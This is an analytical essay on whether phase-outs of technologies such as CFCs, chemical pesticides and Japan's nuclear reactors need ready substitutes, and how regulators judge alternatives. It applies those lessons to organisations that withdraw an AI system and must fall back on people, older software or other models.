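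### When the alternative helps the old product survive

Politicians often treat a substitute as a condition for acting. In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France would ban the weedkiller glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found". Frédéric Goulet quotes this in a chapter of *Technologies in Decline* (2023), edited by Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, and asks whether the growth of an alternative leads to the decline of what it is meant to replace.

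His example is biological pest control in Argentina and Brazil, where farmers use living things or natural substances against pests instead of synthetic chemicals. They can release tiny insects that lay their eggs inside the eggs of the corn borer, a moth that damages maize, which keeps those eggs from hatching. Researchers have worked on such methods since the late nineteenth century. But the methods act more slowly than chemicals and often kill fewer pests, and the organisms are harder to store and transport. Some work only in certain climates.

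Argentina adopted a policy to promote biological control in 2013, and Brazil followed in 2019. Both countries also depend on exports of crops, particularly soybeans, grown with large amounts of chemical pesticide. Many conventional farmers use biological products alongside chemicals rather than in place of them, as part of integrated pest management, which encourages farmers to use every available method. Goulet concludes that the expansion of biological control can support either the decline of chemical pesticides or their continued use. Worldwide sales of chemical pesticides have kept growing.

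This case may be a poor test of whether a ready substitute is enough for a phase-out to succeed, because biological control may be too weak a substitute on large soybean farms and neither country had committed to ending chemical pesticides. But it is evidence against the assumption that governments can promote an alternative and wait for the old product to disappear. As long as farmers are allowed to buy both, a good biological product for one pest gives them little reason to stop spraying against the others.

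### Japan without its reactors

In the year before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, reactors supplied about a quarter of Japan's electricity. Within 14 months they supplied none, and in 2016 their share was still only 1.7%, according to Kerr and Winskel. Power companies restarted mothballed coal, gas and oil plants, which ran on imports because Japan has no significant fossil fuel reserves. Households and businesses also used less electricity.

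This raised electricity prices by between 10% and 40%, depending on the region. Electricity provides about half of Japan's home heating, and research that Kerr and Winskel cite found that the higher prices led to a significant rise in deaths from cold. These deaths were less noticeable to the public and policymakers than the accident was.

Whether Japan had a substitute in 2011 depends on how good a substitute has to be. The mothballed plants already existed and were connected to the grid, so in one sense Japan was better prepared than the refrigerator makers of 1990. But it lacked an equivalent, meaning a source that could supply as much electricity without the extra cost, pollution and dependence on imports. If an expensive stopgap counts as a substitute, Japan moves to the top row of the table and is no longer evidence against the necessity claim.

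It is also debatable whether Japan completed a phase-out. Its reactors stopped because of an accident and the safety concerns that followed, before the government had any plan to end nuclear power. The government adopted one in 2012, but a new government abandoned it in 2014. In February 2025 the cabinet approved an energy plan that no longer mentioned reducing dependence on nuclear power. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that by January 2026 power companies had restarted 15 of the country's 33 reactors. Nuclear power still supplied less than 10% of Japan's energy mix, against a target of 20% for the 2040 financial year. Tokyo's main power company, TEPCO, was charging at least 10% more than two companies in western Japan that had restarted more of their reactors.

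Japan's return to nuclear power has been slow. TEPCO's first reactor to restart, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, began commercial operation in April 2026 after about 14 years out of service. The company has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) on safety improvements at the plant since 2011. Half of the reactor's workers had never worked at an operating nuclear plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*. In September 2026, another company, Chubu Electric, withdrew its application to restart two reactors after admitting it had falsified earthquake data, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

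Japan stopped using a major technology almost at once, with only a costly stopgap to replace it. That cost gave later governments a reason to bring the technology back.

Belgium came closer to what we would expect if a phase-out needs a ready substitute. Its seven reactors supplied about half of its electricity, and a 2003 policy required them to close between 2015 and 2025. In 2015 the government let the three oldest run for another ten years because it feared shortages, and in 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out. Belgium had suffered no accident that made its voters willing to pay more or risk blackouts. Germany did close its reactors, and burned more coal to replace part of their output.

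### Giving up what nobody yet depends on

Clearer evidence against the necessity claim would be a case in which people gave something up and put nothing in its place. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that governments delayed, cancelled or never built. Maas wants to counter the belief that nobody can hold back a strategically useful technology. His examples are mostly military or state programmes, and most of them never had ordinary users:

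- The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which stayed on the drawing board.
- The United States held back from nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several kinds of space-based missile defence, because of their risks and its treaty commitments.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.
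- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like a national internet.
- The United States gave up Project Westford, which put copper needles into orbit to secure military radio communications.
- France abandoned its hovertrains, and concerns about risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing.
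- States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered.

Maas also mentions biological weapons programmes that governments slowed or that never became very effective. He accepts that governments sometimes dropped a project because it looked unworkable, cost too much or duplicated something they already had. In other cases, he argues, they acted because of treaty commitments, public pressure or concerns about risk. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens because a weapon that nobody built is easy to forget.

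These cases provide little evidence about substitutes, because nobody has to find another way to heat a house or get to work when a government cancels a prototype. Cancelling the programmes resembles pausing AI development, which would also leave existing products in use. Maas doubts that the comparison with AI goes very far, partly because some of the abandoned technologies needed long development with nothing profitable to sell along the way; AI companies already have customers.

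Maas's list also includes a few technologies that were already in use when people abandoned them. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, but the armed forces had many other weapons and did not depend on making rain. Electric cars had as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it because buyers preferred petrol cars, so a substitute replaced them.

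Japan's Tokugawa government restricted firearms for about 250 years, which may be the closest example on the list to a real sacrifice. But historians disagree about how far the country gave up guns, and it had less use for them because it was mostly at peace.

None of these is a clear case of people losing something they relied on, getting nothing in return and accepting the loss. They therefore don't refute the broad version of the claim that a phase-out needs a substitute to succeed, though this is partly because that version defines "substitute" loosely.

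### What comparative studies can and cannot test

A larger comparison might show whether alternatives make success more likely. In *Phase-out* (*One Earth*, 2023), Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 academic papers that discussed phase-outs between 1970 and 2021. The papers covered more than 120 targets, including lead shot, cages for hens and dark roofs that make cities hotter. They coded each paper's title, abstract and keywords for details such as the target, motive and type of policy.

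They recorded the wish to replace a product as one possible motive for a phase-out. They did not record whether a substitute existed at the time or whether the phase-out succeeded, so their figures cannot show a link between the two. They also point out that they counted what scientists discussed rather than actual phase-outs. Many papers cover the famous cases, while a little-known failure may not appear in any.

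| Study | Cases | Method | Result on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trencher and colleagues | 870 papers, over 120 targets | Coding of titles, abstracts and keywords | A motive for phase-outs; no test of their effect on success |
| Kerr and Winskel | Six types of energy case, several countries | Literature search, references and expert advice | A critical factor, but delays were common even with a superior alternative |
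| Bento and colleagues | Four energy technologies | Review of 66 articles | Competition from alternatives in all four |
| Goulet | Pesticides in two countries | Study of public policy and industry | Alternatives can support decline or survival |

Bento and colleagues studied incandescent bulbs, heating oil, nuclear power, and petrol and diesel cars, and found competition from alternatives in every case. This is weaker support for the sceptics than it first appears, because they chose technologies that were already declining and concentrated on the regions where the decline was most visible. Their sample therefore cannot show how often a technology survives despite good alternatives.

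In all four cases, the technology lost public approval early because of worries about health, safety or the environment, and competition from alternatives became more prominent later. This suggests that people often turn against a technology before its replacement has won the market, though four cases at different stages of decline are not enough to establish a general sequence.

Kerr and Winskel come closest to testing whether a substitute is enough, because they include phase-outs that stalled or were reversed. They call the availability of superior replacements critical, citing gas replacing coal in Canada. But they also found that governments commonly missed their original dates for closing power plants even when a superior replacement existed. Their cases all come from the energy sector, and they chose ones that people often cite in debates about heating. Delays may be more common in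 energy than in aerosols, for example, because energy systems need expensive equipment that lasts for decades. Still, a good substitute seems to make a phase-out more likely without determining when it will finish.

### What else could explain the successes?

If a substitute isn't enough, some other feature of the successful cases may also have helped. People often point to the small number of CFC producers. A government can negotiate more easily with a few firms than with thousands, but a few firms can also organise against it more easily. Trencher and colleagues found little sign in the literature that a phase-out meets less resistance when it affects few industries. The nuclear, fossil fuel, pesticide and vehicle industries have all delayed or weakened phase-outs. This is only indirect evidence about CFCs, because the number of industries is not the same as the number of firms. Concentration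 seems to help mainly when the same firms can profit from the replacement, as the large bulb makers could.

Phasing out CFCs was also easier because the refrigerant made up a small share of the final cost. Bulbs are cheap too, and the more efficient ones save money on electricity. But lead paint lasted for decades after substitutes appeared, even though pigment is only part of the cost of painting a house and much of the rest is labour. Japan stopped its reactors although this raised the price of electricity, which every household uses. Low cost did not decide whether a phase-out began, though it makes one easier to keep going.

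Visible harm explains that better. Fukushima made many people willing to accept costs that they would have rejected a month earlier. In Britain, an explosion of town gas at the Ronan Point tower block in 1968 helped the authorities to argue for natural gas, which was already replacing town gas. Lead paint had no equivalent event because it usually does its damage slowly and inside private homes. Incandescent bulbs are the exception, because their harm to the climate wasn't visible. Their phase-out needed less public alarm because the replacement was cheap to run and industry largely supported the change. The more frightened people are, the worse a substitute they may therefore accept. That would fit Japan's later return to nuclear power, as fear faded and the costs continued.

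Trade penalties are harder to judge, because among these cases only the CFC treaty clearly relied on them. Governments phased out bulbs and coal power without trade penalties, so a national phase-out doesn't require them. They may matter more when a product crosses borders and countries worry about losing business to those that keep it. The white lead convention of 1921 had no trade penalties, and the United States could stay outside it without losing trade. But the two treaties differ in many other ways, including the number of producers and the kind of harm, so the lack of penalties may not explain the slow progress on lead paint.

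Compensation is common where the owners of the old technology would otherwise lose heavily. Germany promised coal plant owners billions of euros. When the Netherlands moved to natural gas in the 1960s, the government gave the state coal-mining company a share in the new gas business. DuPont needed no such payment to support limits on CFCs, because it expected to earn more from the substitutes. Compensation can therefore replace the profit that a good substitute would have brought to the old producers.

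Alberta's experience fits this explanation. When its government announced that coal power would end by 2030, coal supplied about two-thirds of the Canadian province's electricity, and private companies owned most of the coal plants. The government offered the companies compensation from carbon taxes on industry, and they could convert nearly all the plants to burn gas. The power companies supported the plan, but the coal-mining industry did not, as it had nothing to convert and little prospect of selling its coal abroad.

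## How do regulators judge that a substitute is good enough?

Officials who enforce a ban have to judge substitutes in advance, often while a manufacturer insists that nothing else will work. They lack the hindsight of historians, who can debate whether Japan's mothballed power plants were a good enough substitute for its reactors. The Montreal Protocol's member governments have made such decisions since the 1990s, and their records show the reasons.

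### The essential-use test

In 1992 the parties to the treaty brought the end of CFC production in developed countries forward to 1 January 1996. At the same meeting, in Copenhagen, they agreed on a test for exceptions, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets out. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme, and the secretariat administers the treaty.) A use of a banned substance is essential only if it meets two conditions:

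- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- No technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is acceptable for health and the environment.

Even when a use meets both conditions, regulators allow more of the substance to be made only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions. Stockpiled or recycled material must also be too scarce or too impure to meet the need.

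Under the condition about health, safety and society, an unimportant use has to end whether or not it has a substitute. Hairspray propelled by CFCs would have failed the test even if nobody had found another propellant. Governments therefore needed substitutes only for the uses they considered important.

The rule about stocks explains why the treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, did not recommend exemptions for servicing refrigeration equipment, although many old machines ran only on CFCs. The phase-out covered production and imports, so owners could go on using recycled or stockpiled gas. Airlines still rely on the same rule for halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, but the continuing use of halon 1301 in aviation was on the agenda when the parties met in November 2025. The panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report*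 (2026) covers how much halon remains and where it is.

### Who applies the test

According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009), a company that wants an exemption must persuade its own government to nominate the use by 31 January. A committee of specialists checks the nomination against the criteria and may question the applicant or visit its factory. The panel reviews the committee's findings and reports by the end of April. A working group of governments discusses the report, and the full meeting of the parties decides later that year. In an emergency, the secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes between meetings after consulting the panel.

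An exemption covers a fixed quantity of one substance for a fixed period. The panel reviews the quantity every year and reconsiders every two years whether the use is still essential.

The applicant has to describe the alternatives it investigated and why it found them inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the old product, which is sensible given how soon electronics firms managed without the CFCs they had called essential. But most of the evidence still comes from the applicant, and the criteria don't define how expensive an alternative can be and still count as economically feasible. The experts, and finally the governments, have to decide that case by case.

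By 2009 the panel had recommended exemptions for only a few uses: inhalers, some steps in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle, laboratory work, and one firefighting halon in Russia. It had turned down exemptions for some medical sprays that patients did not inhale for lung disease.

### Asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses a pressurised gas to carry a measured dose of a drug into the lungs, mainly to treat asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. From 1956 the gas was a CFC. A replacement had to be a suitable solvent and safe for sick people to breathe every day. ONdrugDelivery's *Navigating the Transition to Sustainable Medical Propellants*, a trade publication article, explains that nearly all inhalers use partly fluorinated chemicals because few substances have all the necessary properties. Manufacturers also had to reformulate each medicine and get health regulators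 to approve the new version.

Hundreds of millions of patients relied on CFC inhalers when developed countries stopped producing CFCs for other purposes in 1996, and no CFC-free replacement was available, according to UNEP (2016). The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) puts worldwide use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for some 500 million inhalers, or roughly 20 grams each. The table shows the amounts that governments exempted, mainly for inhalers, as listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*.

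| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2015 | 258 |
| 2016 onwards | None |

The amount rose in 2010 because developing countries reached their own deadline for ending CFC production that year and had to apply for exemptions for the first time. China alone received 972 tonnes. The last exemptions, in 2015, went to China and Russia.

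Companies needed time to develop new inhalers, but an exemption they could renew indefinitely would have given them little reason to hurry, so the parties made renewal harder. A CFC inhaler approved in a developed country after 2000 counted as essential only if that particular product passed the original test. From late 2005, a developed country could not obtain any CFCs under the essential-use rules until it had submitted a plan to end its use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common drug for relieving asthma attacks. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for those inhalers. Companies had to show that they were researching alternatives, commit to reformulating each product, and give a timetable. The parties also told manufacturers to hold no more than a year's supply of CFCs.

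The exempted amount fell by more than half between 2004 and 2005, as the salbutamol rule was about to take effect. The rule probably helped, but companies were also bringing out new inhalers in these years, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the rule. The research conditions resemble technology forcing, except that patients could keep using the old product while companies worked on the new one.

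An exemption also didn't guarantee that anyone would make the gas. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2009) had expected one Spanish producer to supply most of the developing countries that needed CFCs for inhalers. Then the European Community banned CFC production from January 2010, and the panel could no longer predict where the gas would come from.

HFC-134a replaced CFCs in most inhalers, as it had in refrigerators. The Medical and Chemical Technical Options Committee's *2018 Assessment Report* concludes that the change caused no significant harm to human health. The committee belongs to the body that had advised on the exemptions, so it was partly assessing its own work. Still, UNEP reports that the use of inhaled treatment doubled during the twenty-year transition, which would be surprising if patients had lost access to it.

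### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Farmers pump methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill pests and diseases, and food companies use it to fumigate mills and stores. It also destroys ozone. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and developed countries had to phase it out by 1 January 2005, with some exemptions.

Those exemptions were large. Scoop's 2004 news report *Parties Move To Protect World’s Vital Ozone Layer* lists two batches for 2005 that total about 14,750 tonnes, nearly a quarter of the 63,800 tonnes consumed in 1991. For 2006 the parties initially agreed on about 11,700 tonnes. The United States could produce or import 6,898 tonnes of that, more than all the other countries combined, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions*. In July 2005 the parties agreed on further exemptions for green peppers in Japan, pasta factories in Canada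 and dry-cured ham in the United States.

Methyl bromide did not have to pass the essential-use test, which would have been hard to meet for uses such as fumigating dry-cured ham. Decision IX/6 of 1997 set separate criteria. A country has to determine that losing the fumigant for a particular use would significantly disrupt a market, and that no feasible alternative is available to that user and suited to the crop and the local circumstances. Market disruption is much easier to show than a danger to health or the functioning of society. Far more uses could therefore qualify as important, and the argument was mostly about whether the alternatives worked.

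The growers did have a reasonable case for judging alternatives locally, because a treatment that controls disease in one field may fail in another with different soil or a different pest. The panel's documents mention several alternatives, including other fumigants and anaerobic soil disinfestation, which deprives the soil of oxygen. The American rules took local conditions into account by allowing California strawberry growers to use methyl bromide in 2015 and 2016 only where they had, or could reasonably expect, specified problems such as moderate to severe root rot.

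In 2025, twenty years after the deadline, Canada could still use 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide on strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries raise, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. CFC exemptions for inhalers lasted about as long, so the lower bar did not obviously make the exemptions last longer. It did allow much more of the old product to be used at first, and for purposes that few people would call essential. A defender could argue that farm exporters might never have accepted the 2005 deadline without this flexibility. By 2025 the permitted amount was less than a thousandth of the 2005 amount.

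### What counts as the function?

Regulators who ask whether an alternative exists have to specify what it is an alternative to. In *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution*, Tickner, Schifano and colleagues (2015) recommend starting with a chemical's purpose and then looking for any way to achieve it. They call this functional substitution and define the purpose at three levels.

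| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical function | What else can do the same chemical job? | Using bisphenol S instead of bisphenol A to develop the colour in till receipts |
| End-use function | What else would work in this product or process? | Making food wrap from a plastic that is flexible without added phthalates |
| Function as service | What does the user need, and is this feature necessary at all? | Washing hands with ordinary soap instead of soap containing the antibacterial triclosan |

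The same product can have different substitutes at different levels. For an inhaler, a chemist would look for another propellant. A product designer might suggest a dry powder inhaler, which needs no propellant. A doctor might ask whether the patient could take a tablet, though this would not suit most people with asthma because inhaled drugs are the main treatment.

The answer also depends on who needs the substitute. Tickner and colleagues point out that a food-can maker has few replacements for the bisphenol A in its linings, but the food company that buys the cans can switch to a different kind of package. A regulator who consulted only the can maker would conclude that there were hardly any substitutes.

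Factories can adopt a chemically similar substitute more easily, and regulators can predict more accurately how people will be exposed to it. But a chemical with a similar structure may be harmful in a similar way. Bisphenol A can mimic the hormone oestrogen, and bisphenol S may do so about as strongly. A wider search that includes new machines and working practices gives more options, but they are harder to compare because each brings different costs and risks.

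### HFCs as a regrettable substitution

A substitute can work well and still cause serious harm of its own, a problem known as regrettable substitution. HFCs, for example, do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) puts the warming effect of HFC-134a at one eighth that of CFC-12. CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,200 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a kilogram of HFC-134a has roughly the effect of 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

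This should not have been a complete surprise. Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs were greenhouse gases, and HFCs are chemically similar. The essential-use test also required alternatives to be acceptable for the environment, and did not limit this to the ozone layer.

Even so, replacing CFCs with HFCs was better for the climate than keeping CFCs. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances was preventing the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2010. This was five to six times the reduction countries had promised under the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Waiting for a harmless refrigerant would have prolonged the use of CFCs, which were much worse than HFCs. The regret applies mainly to uses where companies adopted HFCs although a better option existed, such as household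 refrigerators that could run on hydrocarbons.

In 2009 a team of scientists estimated how much warming governments could prevent by limiting HFCs, and their estimate helped lead to the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Under the amendment, countries count HFCs by their warming effect, so a company can help its country comply by switching to the same weight of a gas that warms less. Each country's cuts are measured against a baseline calculated from its past use.

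| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in October 2026 | 40% below the baseline since 2024 | Frozen at the baseline since 2024 | No limit yet; freeze begins in 2028 |
| Next cut | 70% below in 2029 | 10% below in 2029 | 10% below in 2032 |
| Final limit | 85% below from 2036 | 80% below from 2045 | 85% below from 2047 |

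Most of the world's reductions are therefore still to come. Progress over the next few years depends partly on money for developing countries. In July 2026, a working group of governments in Bangkok discussed how much the treaty's Multilateral Fund will need for 2027 to 2029.

Inhalers are now going through a second change of propellant. In 2018 manufacturers used about 11,500 tonnes of HFCs in some 800 million inhalers. According to UNEP committee figures quoted by EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry body, each dose from a CFC inhaler caused as much warming as 1,500 to 2,000 grams of carbon dioxide. The equivalent is 100 to 340 grams for an HFC-134a inhaler and less than 30 grams for a dry powder inhaler.

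Companies are developing inhalers with two gases that warm the climate far less than current propellants, HFC-152a and HFO-1234ze(E). The European Union is considering restricting PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals, and the proposed definition includes HFO-1234ze(E). EFCTC notes that the outcome is still unknown. If the restriction covers inhalers, manufacturers may have to replace HFO-1234ze(E), itself a substitute for the gases that replaced CFCs.

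### Judging a substitute that is not yet on sale

The inhaler committee could examine finished products, but regulators who set a deadline years ahead have to rely on forecasts. In 1988 an international panel of chemists estimated that new compounds would take five to ten years to reach the market, but HFC-134a took only about two. It also cost less than companies had forecast. By 2015 it cost about $7 a kilogram, which Seidel and colleagues put at slightly more than twice the earlier price of CFCs after inflation.

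A regulator who had insisted in 1988 on a substitute ready within two years would have rejected HFC-134a. California's regulators were too optimistic about how soon batteries would be ready, so there is no simple rule for correcting such forecasts. Regulators can instead set a date and review it, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with exemptions.

Some users may be unable to get a substitute even when it is on sale. Indian companies that wanted to make HFCs could license an existing process only by paying a very high fee, accepting a minority share in a joint venture, or agreeing to limit their exports. They rejected all three options, although one company later produced HFC-134a. China spent $17 million of its payment from the Multilateral Fund on an HFC-134a plant that used a Chinese company's patents.

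### Six questions about a substitute

The checklist below draws on these cases and applies equally to people who would have to take over from an AI system. A substitute may pass for one use and fail for another, so the questions work best when regulators ask them about one use at a time.

- Does it perform the function? Regulators should define the function by what users need, or they may overlook a different process or a simpler product. They also need to know whether it works in the conditions users face, as with fumigants in different soils.
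- Is there enough of it? Seidel and colleagues report that, when governments discussed limits on HFCs in 2015, one concern was whether several suppliers would offer the alternatives. With a single supplier, one closure can leave everyone short, as nearly happened with CFCs for inhalers.
- Can users bear the cost? An average price can hide large differences between users. The cost includes licences, new equipment and retraining, as well as the product itself.
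- Will it be ready within the time allowed? For inhalers, readiness included approval by health regulators as well as a working design. If the date is uncertain, a temporary exemption can cover the gap, provided that it gets harder to renew.
- Does it work with the installed base? If not, someone has to convert the existing equipment, keep it running on recycled supplies, or wait for it to wear out.
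- Does it avoid comparable harm? Regulators should check for harms other than the one that prompted the ban, and compare them with the harm of keeping the old product for longer. HFCs were an improvement on CFCs by this standard, but they still needed limits of their own.

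## What could replace an AI system that is withdrawn from a task?

An organisation that takes an AI system off a task can give the work to people, go back to older software, use an earlier or narrower AI model, buy a model from another supplier, or do less of the work. How well each option works depends on the task.

Suppose that a government office decides claims for disability benefit. Before it used AI, it received 1,000 claims a week, including renewals, and its 50 caseworkers decided 20 each. Now an AI system reads the medical evidence, applies the rules and drafts the letters. Claiming has become quicker, so 3,000 claims arrive each week, and the office has kept only 10 caseworkers, who deal with appeals. Then it has to switch the system off. (The office and its numbers are imaginary.)

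### Five candidates

- *People.* The ten caseworkers go back to deciding claims, and the office recruits or borrows more.
- *Older software.* A program with fixed rules can check a claimant's age and income, but it cannot weigh one doctor's letter against another's.
- *An earlier or narrower AI model.* The office could return to last year's version, or use a small model that only finds dates and diagnoses in medical letters for a caseworker to read.
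- *Another supplier's model.* A competitor's system does the whole job in much the same way.
- *Doing less.* The office could extend existing awards without reviewing them, or pay new claimants a provisional amount and decide later.

The table applies the six questions that came out of the chemical phase-outs.

| | People | Older software | Earlier or narrower AI | Another supplier's AI | Doing less |
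|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it perform the function? | Yes, if they still know how | Simple claims only | Partly, or less accurately | Probably, after testing | Partly |
| Is there enough? | No: 200 claims a week out of 3,000 | Yes | Yes, if the office can run it | Yes, unless many customers switch at once | Yes |
| Is it affordable? | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Similar to before | Depends on how many awards are wrong |
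| Is it ready in time? | Ten people now, others after training | Only if someone has maintained it | Only if someone has kept it | After new contracts and tests | If the law allows it |
| Does it fit the installed base? | Needs files that people can read | May not read today's files | Usually | Needs new connections | Needs few changes |
| Does it avoid comparable harm? | Slow and sometimes inconsistent | Unfair to unusual claimants | May share the fault | May share the fault | Some wrong payments |

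No candidate passes every test. Another supplier's model is the closest to a drop-in substitute, but it may have the same fault that made the office withdraw the first one. Older software is cheap and predictable, but it is only available if someone has maintained it, and it will calculate the wrong amounts if nobody has updated it since benefit rates last changed.

In a consultation draft of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the existing one, which used no AI, and the new model's training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one, which it could do easily because it had not yet retired anything. If it had discovered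 the same problems three years after the switch, it might have had no working model to return to.

Going back to an earlier AI model can also be hard. The Board's draft warns that a new version can make a system perform worse, and that for some kinds of AI it is difficult or impossible to go back. A customer that uses a model over the internet depends on the supplier to keep the old version running. With an open-weight model, whose internal settings the developer has published, the customer can avoid this dependence by storing a copy on its own machines.

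The best substitute may be a combination. If the benefits office relied on people alone, it would need 150 caseworkers to decide 3,000 claims a week, which is 140 more than it has. But suppose that 1,200 of the weekly claims are renewals, which the office extends for six months, and that the old software can decide another 900. That leaves

3,000 − 1,200 − 900 = 900 claims a week

which 45 caseworkers could decide. The office is still 35 short, but it might find 35 by borrowing staff from other departments. After six months the postponed renewals start to come back, at 1,200 a week on top of the new ones, so the office has bought time and not a permanent solution.

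### A chemical is manufactured, but a skill has to be practised

The approaching ban on CFCs made their chemical replacements more plentiful, because it gave companies a reason to build factories for them.

People's skills are different because they last only as long as people use them. Caseworkers get no practice from the claims that the AI system decides. As the system improves, the office sends fewer claims to its staff and has less reason to replace those who leave. The supply of skilled caseworkers therefore tends to shrink while the technology they might have to replace is spreading.

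Advance notice therefore helps the benefits office only if it uses the time to send claims back to people. Five years' warning of a ban on a chemical gives chemists time to improve the alternatives. But if the office lets the AI system go on deciding nearly every claim for five years after a similar warning, its caseworkers will be less practised at the deadline than they were when the government announced it.

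The contrast is not absolute, because a deadline would also give the office a reason to train new caseworkers, and a technology that sits idle can lose its skilled workers too, as Japan's nuclear industry did. But a factory can make more of a chemical from a written process, whereas trainee caseworkers need experienced colleagues to teach them and real claims to practise on. An office that has relied on AI for years is short of both. If many offices had to give up AI at once, they would also compete for the same few experienced people, which would push up wages and make the substitute more expensive when they all needed it.

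IBM has met an early form of this problem. Its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine personnel queries, and people handle the other 6%, including cases that call for ethical judgement, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. Beginners would normally learn on the easy queries. The company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without new recruits "there's no pipeline". IBM wants these people for its ordinary business, but they would also help protect it against losing its AI.

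*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss. In the model, once AI passes a certain level of capability, people hand over so much of the work that their own ability drops sharply, and after the AI is gone they regain it more slowly than they lost it. A society that delegated a skill for ten years would, according to the model, need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the figure is better treated as a warning about the direction of the effect than as an estimate. The paper suggests that organisations hold regular "fire drills" in which people do the work without AI.

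### More work than people ever did

Even if the benefits office had kept all 50 of its original caseworkers in practice, they could decide only a third of today's claims. AI makes a task cheaper, so organisations do more of it, and the old workforce becomes too small to serve as the fallback.

The Financial Stability Board's draft gives several examples from banks, which supplied the figures themselves. One bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day for fraud before it added an AI agent that proposes new detection rules. Analysts approve each rule, but they could never monitor that many signals themselves, however many the bank hired. Without the software, the bank would have to check a small sample of its transactions and accept more fraud. Another bank gave its corporate client managers an AI tool that halves the time they spend preparing for meetings. They now have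 about three times as much contact with clients, including some they had previously neglected. If the bank withdrew the tool, the managers would still know how to do their jobs, but some clients would lose a service they had only recently begun to receive.

In such cases, returning the work to people also means doing less of it. That may be acceptable. Nobody is badly hurt if a bank's clients get fewer meetings, but a disabled person who waits a year for a decision may be unable to pay the rent. Whether the fallback is adequate depends on whether someone has decided in advance which work can wait.

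### Someone has to know good work when they see it

Whichever substitute the office chooses, its staff must be able to tell whether the decisions are right. This is hard for caseworkers who have dealt only with appeals, because they don't see the people who were wrongly refused and gave up, or those who received money they weren't entitled to.

The Financial Stability Board's draft says that people overseeing AI need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists the belief that human involvement guarantees good oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken oversight, and suggests investigating cases where people approve almost everything an AI agent recommends. For tasks with no verified set of right answers to test a system against, the draft notes that firms may use subject-matter experts as evaluators. An office with no experts left would have trouble choosing even a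 new AI system for such tasks, because nobody there could judge the answers each system gave.

The benefits office could deal with both problems by having caseworkers decide a random 5% of claims before they see the AI system's recommendation. The comparison would show where the system and the caseworkers disagree, and the caseworkers would stay in practice. But at the old rate of 20 claims a week each, these 150 weekly claims would take up three-quarters of the time of the ten caseworkers who remain, so the office would have to hire more people for appeals. A manager who had bought the system to save money might well refuse, so few organisations are likely to do this unless a regulator insists.

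### Why another AI system solves only some of the problem

Whether one AI system can stand in for another depends on why the first one had to go.

| Reason for the withdrawal | Another supplier's AI | An earlier version of the same AI | People and rule-based software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier goes bankrupt | Yes | Only if the customer has its own copy | Yes |
| The latest version has a new fault | Yes | Yes, if someone kept it | Yes |
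| Current models all share a fault | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The law forbids AI from deciding claims | No | No | Yes |
| Large data centres are unavailable | Probably not | Only if it runs on local machines | Yes, if the software is local |

"Yes" here means only that the reason for the withdrawal doesn't rule the substitute out. People still have to be numerous and skilled enough.

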